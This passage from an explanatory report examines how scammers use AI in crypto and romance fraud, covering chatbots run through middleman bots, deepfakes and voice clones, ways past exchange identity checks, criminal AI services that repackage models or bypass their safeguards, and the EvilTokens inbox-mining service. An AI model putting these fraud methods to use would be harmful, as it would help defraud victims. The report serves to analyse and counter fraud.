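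Enforcement is harder when scammers reach AI models through middlemen. Anthropic (2025) investigated a Telegram bot, advertised for romance scams, that gave users access to several AI models. The advertising described Claude as a "high EQ model", meaning one with high emotional intelligence. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, though not all of them were necessarily scammers. People who use such a bot don't need their own account with an AI company, so the company may see only the bot's traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed a network of fake dating apps among the operations the company had disrupted since December 2025.

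People also use chatbots to protect themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them.

The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. If people made three million checks in a month, a ratio of at most three to one would mean at least a million uses by scammers. OpenAI can also count only the scams it recognises, and a request to translate "I hope you slept well" looks innocent. A scammer can send one good opening message to thousands of people, whereas one check may save one person.

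### One operator, hundreds of conversations

In its article on AI and crypto fraud, TRM Labs wrote that AI systems could sustain conversations with hundreds of victims at once while keeping a consistent memory and tone. In August it went further and wrote that a single operator "can now run hundreds of simultaneous victim conversations", but it cited no operator who had done so.

Gressel and colleagues write that workers in scam compounds already manage dozens of conversations at a time. If AI raised that number from 30 to 300, the increase would be tenfold.

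Copying and pasting probably can't achieve that. Suppose each victim sends 20 messages a day, and a worker needs 30 seconds to paste each one into ChatGPT, check the answer and send it. Each victim would take ten minutes a day, so the worker could handle 72 in a 12-hour shift. Handling 300 would take 50 hours. If the software sends the replies by itself, the worker has more than two minutes a day to check on each of the 300. TRM's claim therefore depends on the kind of automation that Gressel and colleagues' insiders described as only being in trials.

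The experiment shows that the software is possible, but not that one person can supervise it across hundreds of relationships. In the Date Bait case, the scammers' own messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, but OpenAI could not verify the number. It also referred to a whole operation, with departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising staff. OpenAI's estimate of hundreds of targets for the Poipet network likewise covers everyone involved.

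A lone operator can reach a large audience more easily by broadcasting than by talking to each person separately. Trend Micro, a security company, describes a man who used Google's Gemini to write posts for a Telegram channel in the voice of a patriotic American veteran. He also promoted a crypto token and ran a chatbot. Trend Micro concluded that AI had enabled one person to do a team's work. Romance baiting is harder to run this way than a channel that sends everyone the same post, because a victim expects the scammer to remember what they said the day before.

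Scammers have also used AI to help them play several characters for one target. In one operation OpenAI investigated in 2025, people who joined a WhatsApp investment group saw about six members discussing their trades. Scammers had invented the whole discussion and used ChatGPT to translate it from Chinese in a single block. This also saves labour, but it doesn't increase the number of victims per worker.

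Even with automated chat, a person would have to take over when victims were ready to invest. If 300 conversations produced 30 willing investors in the same month, senior staff would need to guide all 30 through buying cryptocurrency, making deposits and paying invented fees. One operator could therefore plausibly handle hundreds of conversations during greetings and small talk, but nobody has shown that one operator can handle hundreds of complete scams.

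### Are chatbots replacing trafficked workers?

TRM's August report says in its chapter on scams that conversations with victims have moved from human operators to AI chat. But its outlook says that scam compounds still depend on a large trafficked workforce, and that replacing these workers would be a significant shift. The outlook's account fits the other evidence better.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than API access to an LLM. Captive workers can also bring in ransoms, which a company would lose if it replaced them with software. One survivor's family paid $40,000 to get them out of Myanmar.

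The Poipet network was still recruiting when OpenAI investigated it. Its members used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals, accommodation and work permits. They also kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine what had happened to any particular worker. In 2025, OpenAI had banned a scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places.

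In these cases AI helped the bosses manage their workers. It may also have let them exploit a wider range of people. A gang that targets Americans no longer has to find recruits who write good English, and a supervisor who speaks only Chinese can give orders to Indonesian staff. Date Bait used ChatGPT for this kind of translation.

If each worker can handle twice as many victims, a gang can halve its staff or pursue twice as many people. Its choice depends partly on whether it can find enough new victims and enough senior staff to take their money. Free Malaysia Today describes the compounds as only partly staffed by trafficking victims, so automation could also put willing scammers out of work.

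Gressel and colleagues believe full automation is coming. They point to falling API prices, competition between gangs, and police raids, which threaten a building full of people much more than they threaten software on a rented server. They had already seen more automation of first contact and early trust-building over the previous year. Their interviews about AI ended in 2025, so the cost comparison may already be out of date. The workers who send greetings are likely to be the first undercut by software, since bots already do part of that job.

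## Faked faces, voices and identity documents

A chatbot can write Daniel's messages for weeks, but when Helen asks for a video call, the scammers need to show her a face. They use deepfakes, hired models or both. Scammers also use fakes to make celebrities appear to promote frauds and to open exchange accounts under false names. People and much of the software built to detect fakes miss many of them. It is much harder to say how much money the fakes bring in.

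### How the fakes differ

The maker of a recorded deepfake video can start from a written description or a single still picture. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), three freely available models took between 3 and 33 minutes to generate a five-second clip of someone speaking, using one data-centre chip. The maker can throw away bad attempts and publish only the best. But a recording can't include an answer to an unexpected question, so it suits a broadcast better than a conversation.

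A live face swap copies its user's movements during a video call. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public photograph and a consumer graphics card are enough to make one. The software has to finish each frame almost instantly, which leaves no time to correct mistakes. The picture may flicker, the edge of the new face may show, and the likeness may weaken when the head turns far or something passes in front of it.

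Voice cloning needs a short recording of the person, and TRM Labs wrote in 2025 that a few seconds of audio could be enough. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains that one part of the software extracts the characteristics of the voice, and another applies them to typed text or to someone else's speech. Because the software doesn't copy what the person knows, a question about a shared memory may expose the caller even if the voice is perfect.

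### The Elon Musk giveaway

Scammers ran "double-your-bitcoin" giveaways before they had deepfakes. They took over popular YouTube channels, renamed them and streamed genuine interviews with Musk or other well-known people, with a scam website laid over the picture. TRM Labs found that by mid-2024 they were using deepfakes in which the celebrity appeared to promote the website.

In the June 2024 case, TRM thinks the stream was probably live during the roughly 20 minutes when several victims paid. Most of the money went on to a few large exchanges, mainly MEXC. Small amounts went to a cybercrime group and two darknet markets, which are hidden websites that sell illegal goods. TRM calculated that the scammers received at least $5 million between March 2024 and January 2025.

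That sum covers about ten months of activity, not one video. Some of it may have come from older streams with genuine footage, since the period begins before the date by which TRM had seen deepfakes in these giveaways. A deepfake of Musk recommending the website is probably more persuasive than genuine footage in which he never mentions it, but TRM doesn't compare how much the two kinds of stream earned.

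The study by Shykula and colleagues gives some idea of how many viewers might notice a fake. They showed short, silent clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the new AI-generated videos as fake and 76.0% of the comparable real videos as real.

The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates this result. The volunteers called 52.6% of the fake clips fake but only 24.0% of the real ones, whereas guessing would have produced the same rate for both. But they failed to distinguish one model's clips from real ones, calling only 25.2% of them fake.

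Unlike the volunteers, people watching a Musk stream can hear the sound, watch for longer and compare the speaker with the Musk they know. But the volunteers knew they were looking for fakes, while someone browsing YouTube may not think to check.

### Impersonating a boss, a relative or a partner

The Hong Kong video meeting with deepfaked executives became public in February 2024, when news outlets reported that the employee had paid out $25 million. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, cited the case when it warned banks about deepfakes later that year. TRM Labs describes the fakes as live, although recordings could also work if the executives give orders and the employee mostly listens. TRM doesn't say that the employee paid in cryptocurrency. If the money left by bank transfer, it falls outside TRM's scam totals.

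Families face a similar fraud by phone. A scammer clones someone's voice, calls a relative and claims to need money urgently. In a variation TRM finds most common in Asia, the supposed friend or relative asks for a favour or recommends an investment that they say has already made them money.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that participants mistook a clone for the real person in about 80% of comparisons. When they had to say whether a voice was real or fake, they caught only about 60% of the AI voices. The 80% figure matters more for family fraud, because a mother who gets a call imitating her son is trying to judge whether the caller is him, rather than whether the voice is AI-generated. She probably knows his voice far better than participants knew the voices in the study, but she has to judge it while frightened.

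Other studies have produced very different detection rates. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites one in which more than 1,200 participants were right 73% of the time, and a review of many studies that put the average at 62%. The review's figure for audio combined only eight results and had a wide margin of error.

The lowest rate comes from a small test that used scam scripts. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard the openings of 16 scam calls and correctly judged only 37.5% of them as human or AI. That is worse than guessing, but the clips used just two AI voices and two human speakers, so anyone who misjudged one voice could make the same mistake four times. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, often with some confidence.

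Practice may not help people much in recognising AI voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying them. Hanging up and calling the relative's usual number is safer because it works however good the clone is.

Romance-baiting scams also use live face swaps, although the evidence for individual cases can be thin. TRM Labs published a picture from a video call with a probable scammer whose hairline looked unnatural, and AI detection tools supported the company's suspicion of a deepfake. The scam and others connected to it had received at least $60 million, mostly on the Ethereum blockchain. This large operation probably used a face swap, but the total doesn't show how much of the money depended on it, since victims may have paid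 after weeks of text messages without ever asking for a call.

Some scammers hire people for these calls. The women in Cambodia who advertised themselves as "real face models" were looking for work with scam compounds and online casinos, and some also claimed experience as "AI models". TRM thinks scammers use real people partly to reassure victims who have heard about deepfakes. But the scammers' deepfake software can also alter the hired person's face to resemble a particular person.

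In August 2026 TRM Labs wrote that live face swaps and cloned voices were increasingly replacing human stand-ins on such calls, but it didn't say how often. A face swap still requires someone to sit in front of the camera and move, so each call would occupy one worker. That worker wouldn't need to look like Daniel's photographs, however, so several people could take turns playing him.

### Getting past identity checks

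An exchange's identity check doesn't protect Helen, because she passes it honestly. It is a bigger obstacle for the scammers, who need their own accounts to cash out and may have to pass a second check if an exchange freezes their funds. TRM Labs has seen criminals sell AI services for passing both checks.

FinCEN issued its deepfake alert on 13 November 2024, after financial institutions reported more suspected cases in 2023 and 2024. Criminals had altered or generated images for driving licences and passports, and combined AI-generated pictures with stolen or invented personal details. Some opened accounts this way and used them to receive and launder money from other frauds. FinCEN did not say how many accounts they opened, and the institutions often only suspected that AI had produced the documents.

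The alert's warning signs include a customer whose face doesn't fit the date of birth on the document, or whose photo turns up in an online gallery of AI-generated portraits. A customer may also cite repeated technical problems during a live check and ask to switch to another channel. Another sign is a new account that receives money and immediately sends it to an overseas crypto exchange, which a bank can notice even if it can't tell that the documents are fake.

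Having staff check photographs by eye may add little protection. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of fake face images and found that untrained people were often little better than chance at spotting high-quality ones.

FinCEN recommends live checks, in which the customer must respond by audio or video, but warns that criminals may be able to fake the responses. Firc and colleagues tested such a check in 108 sessions. Six volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used a live face swap in the other 72. They held still for two seconds and then followed random instructions, such as turning their head or smiling, while software looked for signs of a fake.

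The system missed 2.8% of the attacks (two of 72) and rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions (four of 36). With so few sessions, the true miss rate could be as high as 10%. Firc and colleagues also left out sessions that ran over the time limit and did not record how many. The instructions helped overall, but one type of instruction made a particular face-swap program harder to detect than when the person held still. The researchers therefore recommend testing the instructions again as the attack software changes.

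Rejecting 11.1% of honest customers would be expensive for an exchange. If 100,000 people applied and 1,000 of them used a face swap, the exchange would turn away about 11,000 honest customers and let about 28 attackers through. It could loosen the check to keep more of those customers, but that would also let more attackers through.

TRM's August report says that AI "now defeats" identity checks, but it doesn't estimate how often. It also says that AI-assisted checks and deepfake detection have become standard when exchanges accept new customers. Both claims can be true if exchanges stop many fakes but miss some.

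In September 2026, US regulators supported a different approach, saying that banks and credit unions could verify customers with mobile driving licences and other government-issued digital credentials (Kimery, 2026, *Federal regulators say mDLs can be used for bank identity checks*). The issuer signs each credential digitally, and a bank's software can verify the signature, so a forger needs more than a convincing picture. Banks still have to meet their other legal duties (McConvey, 2026, *FinCEN digital credential guidance leaves banks responsible for identity assurance*). A digital licence doesn't stop a real person from opening an account and lending it to a gang.

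That older method still matters. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports from financial institutions about suspected crypto investment scams, involving about $12.7 billion between September 2023 and the end of 2025. Its announcement describes false identities, shell companies and money mules, and says scam centres buy account creation as a service. It mentions "emerging technologies" but not deepfakes, though FinCEN's 2026 guidance on relationship investment scams still refers institutions to the 2024 deepfake alert.

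TRM lists the EU's AI Act among the measures that support exchanges' defences, but *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* (Jakimenko, 2026) argues that the Act lacks necessary rules on identity verification.

### Detection software outside the laboratory

Researchers often score a detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 100%, and one that guesses scores 50%.

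Many detectors do well on fakes that resemble their training examples and badly on new kinds. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. One scored 94.3% on a familiar type of deepfake but 49.8% on new AI-generated videos, and none scored above 69.7% on the new videos. In a follow-up test, retraining the best detector on clips from one new video model raised its average score from 76.0% to 82.3%, but retraining it on clips from another lowered the average to 72.3%.

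Other researchers have tried to test detectors under realistic conditions. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, used deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested commercial tools on real political deepfakes. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, created more than 500,000 fake images with recent tools and tested detectors on them.

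| Test | Detectors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Castaneda and colleagues | Three open-source models | 61% to 69% accuracy |
| | Best commercial detector | 82% accuracy |
| | A simple open-source model, retuned | 81% accuracy |
| *Fit for Purpose?* | One of the weaker commercial tools | 49.6% accuracy, 68.6% AUC |
| Pirogov and Artemev | A range of modern detectors | Fewer than half above 60% AUC |

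The commercial tool with 49.6% accuracy still tended to give fakes higher scores than real images, as its AUC shows, so it may have set the wrong cut-off for calling something fake. Pirogov and Artemev also found that ordinary image compression could make detectors much worse. This is a problem for exchanges because phones and websites routinely compress the pictures customers upload.

These error rates also limit how confident TRM can be in its suspected face swap. Suppose the strange hairline alone gave a 50% chance that the face was a deepfake. If a detector that is right 82% of the time for both real and fake faces then called the image fake, the probability would rise to 82%. That would be good supporting evidence, but there would still be an 18% chance that the face was real. TRM hasn't said which tools it used or how accurate they are.

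### TRM's deepfake losses

TRM Labs reported in August 2026 that losses from deepfake scams in less than eight months of that year were about 3.6 times the total for all of 2025, an increase of 263%. It also reported a roughly 400-fold rise in AI-scam losses between the first and second quarters of 2026. TRM gave no dollar totals for either comparison, and both depend on victims noticing that AI was used and reporting it.

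TRM applied its warning about a small base and one outsized report only to the 400-fold figure. It lists the 263% figure among its key takeaways without that warning. But if the outsized report involved a deepfake, it would have inflated the 263% figure too.

An invented example shows how much one report could matter. Suppose both figures cover the same scams and nobody reported losses after June. If losses were $100,000 in the first quarter of 2026, they would be $40 million in the second, and the 2025 total would be about $11 million, or an average of $2.8 million a quarter. Losses in the second quarter of 2026 would then be about 14 times that average, and the increase from the first quarter would look so extreme mainly because first-quarter losses were unusually low.

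If the outsized report accounted for $35 million of the $40 million, the remaining losses in the first half of 2026 would be about $5 million, slightly less than in an average half of 2025.

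## The market for scam tools and the cost of a scam

The gang that cheated Helen, the invented bookkeeper, could have bought its face-swap software, list of widows and trading site from other criminals. AI tools have become a regular part of this trade, and many are cheap. How much they add to scammers' earnings is harder to establish.

### Who sells what

Burns Koven told the Senate that Chinese-language sellers offer everything a scam needs, including social media profiles, software for calling and texting in bulk, lists of potential victims with phone numbers, voice-cloning and deepfake tools, fake investment platforms and money laundering. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* describes the specialists Chainalysis has observed, such as developers who write phishing software, brokers who sell data about targets, and thieves who turn stolen information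 into money. Scam syndicates also sell fraud tools and laundering, recruitment and trafficking services to one another, according to UNICRI (2026), a UN institute that studies crime.

Some of the most productive tools don't depend on AI. The senders of the E-ZPass toll messages used Lighthouse, a kit sold through Telegram that supplies hundreds of templates for fake websites. Burns Koven testified that in 20 days scammers used Lighthouse to create about 200,000 fraudulent sites, which attracted more than a million potential victims in at least 121 countries. If the total was close to a million, each site drew only about five people on average, so scammers could abandon a site without losing many potential victims.

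Criminals can't sue a seller who takes their money and disappears, so many trade through "guarantee" marketplaces, which advertise sellers and hold a buyer's payment in escrow until the seller delivers. Huione Guarantee and its rival Xinbi dominated this business for several years. Sellers described their goods in easily understood code words and built reputations through customer reviews.

Huione Guarantee had effectively closed by January 2026, after FinCEN cut its parent group off from the US financial system and Telegram removed some of its accounts. The sellers carried on elsewhere with little interruption. Burns Koven said most of them advertise on several platforms rather than relying on one.

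Chainalysis estimated that some of the AI sellers took in $18 million in 2024 and that their revenue had grown by 1,900% (20-fold) since 2021, according to DL News' *Scammers' use of AI to steal crypto will ramp up ‘exponentially’*. One seller on Huione Guarantee offered "face-changing services" for $200.

The $18 million in visible purchases is less than 1% of what scammers who used AI took in 2024, which was about $2.4 billion based on Chainalysis's estimates. Either the tools are very cheap for what they do, or scammers pay for most of them in ways that don't appear on the ledger.

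Chainalysis also found a wallet that received money from a pig-butchering scam three days after it paid a Huione seller for AI software. The company took this as a sign of how quickly scammers can start using the software. But these scams normally take weeks, so the victim had probably been talking to the scammers well before the purchase.

Passing an identity check may cost even less than $200. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* cites an estimate of about $20 and 30 minutes from Socure, which sells detection software. Socure also found that feeding a fake video directly into the checking software beat standard live checks 58% of the time. At $20 per attempt, a success would cost about $34 on average, or about $700 against a check as good as the one Firc and colleagues tested, which missed 2.8% of face swaps. The comparison is rough because the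 attacks differed, but it shows how much the cost of a false identity depends on the exchange.

### Chatbots for criminals

Criminals can also buy chatbots without the usual safeguards, though these have been less impressive than advertised. Barracuda's *Evil-GPT* (2025) describes one that went on sale for $10 in 2023. Purpose-built chatbots like it have since declined, and attackers have moved to mainstream models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

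Most of the criminal AI services on sale in early 2026 were repackaged versions of existing models, according to the security company Rapid7. Sellers put a new interface on a commercial model, adapted a freely available one or bypassed a model's safeguards, then charged a subscription. Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University studied services that produced malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of their work, reports that most were not very effective. The sellers charged far less than ordinary malware vendors, so buyers who got poor results lost little money.

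### What the UN found

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has followed this market across Southeast Asia. According to The Record, the agency found in an earlier report that criminals no longer had to write malware, launder money or steal data about victims themselves, because they could buy these services, often cheaply. It also saw strong evidence that data markets were moving to Telegram.

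Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 UNODC described a "criminal service infrastructure" that supports organised crime around the world. Its tools include generative AI for phishing, live deepfake calls, and translation that lets a group target speakers of many languages at once. Satellite connections keep scam compounds running in remote or closely watched places. UNODC wants governments to coordinate across borders and to address communications, finance and online marketplaces together.

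OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* cites a UNODC figure that "malvertising" incidents rose by 42% in 2025. In malvertising, criminals spread malicious software through legitimate advertising networks. The figure covers attacks with and without AI, so it is little help in judging TRM's 500%.

### EvilTokens

EvilTokens was a subscription service that used AI to exploit stolen email accounts for fraud. Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*). Criminals used it for business email compromise rather than romance baiting.

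An attack began with a phishing email about something ordinary, such as an invoice or a shared file. The email gave the victim a code to enter on a genuine Microsoft page. Entering the code approved the criminal's login, so the criminal never needed the password, and changing it did not necessarily end their access.

The AI was most useful after criminals had broken into an inbox. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that a chatbot summarised and translated the victim's emails, found conversations about payments and worked out who could approve them. It then suggested whom to impersonate and drafted the message. Microsoft said that criminals used to need days or weeks to search an inbox for such opportunities, and that EvilTokens largely automated the search, cutting it to minutes. The operators had built much of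 the service with AI coding tools, and it used several companies' models.

Customers paid in cryptocurrency on the Tron blockchain. Kapko and Greig report a price of $1,500 to join and $500 a month. A Coinbase investigator quoted in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) put it at $100 to $300 a month. Coinbase traced about $1.1 million in more than 1,000 deposits from over 700 addresses.

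Those totals fit the higher price much better. If 700 customers each paid the joining fee once and the other 300 deposits were monthly fees, the operators would have received $1.2 million. A thousand payments of $100 to $300 would total only $100,000 to $300,000. The dates also differ. Coinbase traced payments from October 2025, but Microsoft dates the launch to February 2026. An earlier, cheaper version could explain both discrepancies.

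Nobody knows how much EvilTokens' customers stole. Microsoft matched 13 FBI complaints to the service, with losses of about $1.7 million, or roughly $131,000 per complaint, and called this a conservative estimate. If the service worked well, the true total must be higher, because customers paid $1.1 million in fees. Some of the roughly 1,000 users may well have lost money on their subscriptions. Sellers collect the fee either way, so strong sales of a criminal tool don't prove that it works.

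### What the takedown achieved

On 15 September 2026, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled more than 175 supporting domains under a US court order. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, and released them on bail. Kapko dates the arrests to 18 September and Roberts to 11 September. TRM Labs helped trace the service's cryptocurrency towards places where its operators could cash out.

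The action interrupted the service, and the partners warned potential victims. It came before the operators had finished tools for attacking Gmail and Okta, a login service for businesses. It is unknown whether the action reduced fraud, and Microsoft lawyer Steven Masada warned that the model would outlast EvilTokens.

Earlier takedowns also damaged sellers, but their customers may have gone to someone else. RedVDS, which rented cheap virtual computers to criminals, lost more than 95% of its infrastructure after Microsoft acted against it in January 2026, according to Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA*. Some other operators shut down or retreated to closed channels.

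Criminals often combined RedVDS with Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service, and used other suppliers for mass mailing and hosting. Microsoft (2026) argues that removing one service can therefore disrupt many others. The same division of labour also lets a gang that loses its phishing supplier replace it and keep the rest.

### The profit on a scam

Cheap tools matter because of how a scam makes money. A simple formula gives the profit:

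Profit = *N* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *q*) − *N* × *c* − *F*

Here *N* is the number of people the scammers approach, *p* is the share who pay, and *L* is the average loss. *q* is the share of the money that victims or police recover, *c* is the cost of approaching one person, and *F* is the fixed cost, such as rent or the fee to join EvilTokens.

TRM Labs makes three claims about the economics of fraud, each about a different part of the formula. Testing many small campaigns would raise *p*, and payments that are hard to reverse would lower *q*. Replacing staff with software would lower *c*, and also *F* if a gang no longer needs a call centre.

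Without fixed costs, scammers break even when *p* = *c* ÷ (*L* × (1 − *q*)). Chainalysis's average scam payment in 2025, $2,764, can serve as *L*. If nobody recovers any money (*q* = 0) and each approach costs $5 (*c*), scammers break even when about 0.18% of the people they approach pay, or one in 553. If AI cuts the cost to $0.05, the share falls to 0.0018%, or one in about 55,000.

The $5 and $0.05 are assumptions, and $2,764 is the average payment, not the average loss per victim. Helen made at least three payments. If a typical victim made ten payments of that size, the break-even rates would be a tenth as high. With the 2024 average payment of $782, the break-even rate at $5 per approach would have been 0.64%. The rise in the average payment alone would therefore have lowered the rate.

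The table shows what happens to a gang that approaches 100,000 people and has no fixed costs. At the start, 0.2% of them pay $2,764 each, nobody recovers money, and each approach costs $5.

| Change from the starting point | Victims | Money the gang keeps | Cost of approaches | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $552,800 | $500,000 | $52,800 |
| 10% of the money recovered | 200 | $497,520 | $500,000 | −$2,480 |
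| Share who pay doubles to 0.4% | 400 | $1,105,600 | $500,000 | $605,600 |
| Cost per approach falls to $0.05 | 200 | $552,800 | $5,000 | $547,800 |
| Cost falls to $0.05, 90% recovered | 200 | $55,280 | $5,000 | $50,280 |

Cutting costs by 99% raises the gang's profit about tenfold, but the number of victims stays at 200 and they lose as much as before. TRM's claim about costs could therefore be right even though its figures show that total losses hardly moved in 2025. Losses grow when scammers use the savings to approach more people.

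Cheaper contact gives scammers a reason to target people who were previously not worth their time. Suppose the gang gets another list of 100,000 people, of whom only 0.01% will pay. The ten victims would bring in $27,640. At $5 per approach, the gang would lose more than $470,000, so it would leave these people alone. At $0.05, it would make $22,640.

Doubling the share who pay (*p*) is worth slightly more to this gang than the 99% cost cut, and it doubles the number of victims. TRM's argument has the least direct evidence for *p*, because the phishing trials counted only clicks.

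Recovering stolen money does the most damage to gangs with high costs. At $5 per approach, recovering just 10% of the money pushes the gang into a loss. At $0.05 per approach, police and exchanges would have to recover about 90% to bring the gang's profit back down to what it was at $5 with no recovery.

### Can costs really fall that far?

A hundredfold fall in *c* is easy to imagine for spam, where an LLM can write another message for almost nothing. In romance baiting, most of the cost comes after someone replies, when a worker has to chat with them for weeks.

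Suppose an opening message costs $0.01, 2% of people reply, and each conversation that follows takes $250 of staff time. The average cost per person approached is $0.01 + 0.02 × $250, or $5.01. Making the opening message free would save only one cent per person. If ChatGPT let each worker handle twice as many conversations, staff time would fall to $125 per conversation and the average cost per person to $2.51.

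To bring the average down to $0.05, the gang would have to spend only $2 on each weeks-long conversation. That would require software that does nearly all the chatting by itself, and the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described such software only in trials. With the copying and pasting the insiders reported, halving the cost is a more realistic guess than dividing it by 100.

Services such as EvilTokens lower *F* instead. A newcomer who paid the joining fee and 12 monthly fees would spend $7,500 in a year, far less than it would cost to hire programmers to build something similar. One theft of $131,000, the average in the matched FBI complaints, would cover the fees for many years, so the fees probably keep very few criminals out of fraud against businesses.

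### Scams that buy AI tools

Chainalysis has compared the revenue of scams that made visible blockchain payments to AI vendors with the revenue of scams that did not. The vendors were often Chinese sellers on Telegram offering face-swap software, deepfakes and LLMs. Burns Koven presented the results to the Senate.

| Measure | Visible payments to AI vendors | No visible payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
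| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |

Dividing the daily takings by the daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the scams that bought AI tools and $133 for the others. This is only a rough guide because it mixes medians with averages, but the typical payment seems to have been about the same size in both groups. The scams that bought AI tools received many more payments, which suggests that they took in more because of a larger *N* × *p*, not a larger *L*.

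The ledger can't separate *N* from *p*, because it doesn't record the people who refused to pay. Burns Koven testified that the extra transfers indicated AI was helping scammers manage more victims, and that the extra money suggested AI was making larger scams more persuasive. Either may be true, but a gang with nine times as many workers could produce the same figures without AI. The comparison also leaves out costs, so it can't test TRM's claim that AI makes fraud cheaper.

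The Next Web described the result as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared different operations, which probably differed in much more than their use of AI. Large gangs have more money, run more kinds of scam and buy more of everything.

That alone could produce the whole gap, even if AI had no effect. For example, suppose small gangs take in $500,000 each and large ones $5 million. Gangs that buy AI tools would average $3.2 million if 60% of them were large, and the other gangs would average $725,000 if only 5% were large, almost exactly what Chainalysis found.

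Burns Koven's testimony strongly suggests that something like this is going on. Scams that bought phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. The second figure is probably so high because big operations buy profiles in bulk and small ones don't. It is hard to believe that the profiles themselves multiply a gang's income by 238. The ratio for AI, 4.5, is modest by comparison.

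Chainalysis's methods may add to the gap. The company can see that scammers paid an AI vendor only if it has identified the wallet they used for expenses. In those cases, it has probably also identified more of the wallets that received victims' money, which would make the scams look larger.

Hidden AI use, by contrast, makes the ratio understate AI's effect. A gang that uses free ChatGPT accounts, runs a free model on its own computers or pays by card counts as having no visible AI payments. Suppose that AI doubled takings from $500,000 to $1 million, and that half of the comparison group secretly used it. That group would average $750,000, and the ratio would be 1.33 instead of 2. The true effect of AI could therefore be smaller or larger than the reported ratio of 4.5 suggests, but the very high ratios for other tools make a smaller effect more likely.

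### How to isolate AI's effect

A better study would compare each gang's daily takings before and after its first payment to an AI vendor, then subtract the change at gangs of similar size, age and type that had not yet paid one. If the buyers' takings rose from $1,000 to $3,000 a day while the similar gangs' rose from $1,000 to $2,500, the estimated effect of the purchase would be $500 a day, not $2,000.

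Gangs may buy AI tools at a time when they are hiring and expanding for other reasons. Researchers could check whether the buyers were already growing faster before the purchase. They could also run the same calculation on purchases that should have little effect on persuasion, such as web hosting. If takings rose just as much after a gang bought hosting, the purchases would be a sign of expansion rather than its cause. Chainalysis already has much of the data for these checks.

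Takedowns offer another test because gangs don't choose when they happen. If an AI vendor suddenly disappeared, researchers could compare its customers' takings with those of similar gangs that used other suppliers. The closure of Huione Guarantee would be a poor test, since it affected laundering as well as AI tools and the sellers quickly moved elsewhere. The EvilTokens takedown would be better, because Coinbase has traced its customers' payments and its websites went down on a known date. But companies often pay false invoices by bank transfer, so researchers would need bank records as well as the ledger to see whether the thefts stopped.

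## How the money moves and how payments are stopped

After a victim pays, the thieves have to turn cryptocurrency into spendable money before anyone freezes it. Banks, police, exchanges and stablecoin issuers can stop a payment. The amounts they report stopping are small compared with the losses, and few victims of crypto scams have a legal right to get their money back.

### From the victim's bank to the cash-out

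Helen, the invented bookkeeper, moved her $60,000 from her bank to her own account at an exchange, and from there to the scammers' address. The money was still hers until that last transfer. The bank or the exchange could have stopped her before then, but neither could reverse the payment afterwards.

The thieves then pass the money through other addresses, swap it for other cryptocurrencies, and move it between blockchains through services called bridges. FinCEN reports that scam centres hire professional launderers, who set up shell companies and use networks of money mules and exchanges outside the United States.

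Stablecoins made up 84% of verified scam payments in 2025, or about $19 billion, which issuers could in principle have frozen. Scammers used to leave much of the money they received in their wallets. Since 2024, according to TRM Labs, many networks have moved it within 48 hours, and the average balance in scam wallets has fallen sharply. Scammers often switch into ether or DAI, which are harder to freeze, and return to stablecoins just before cashing out. TRM doesn't say what share of the money moves within 48 hours.

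Victims usually take much longer than that to recognise the scam. Most realised only when someone demanded a fee to release their money, according to The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*. If Helen got the tax demand three weeks after sending the $60,000, the thieves could have moved it 19 days before she had any reason to call the police. Only the tax payment might still have been recoverable.

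### Prince Group and Huione Pay

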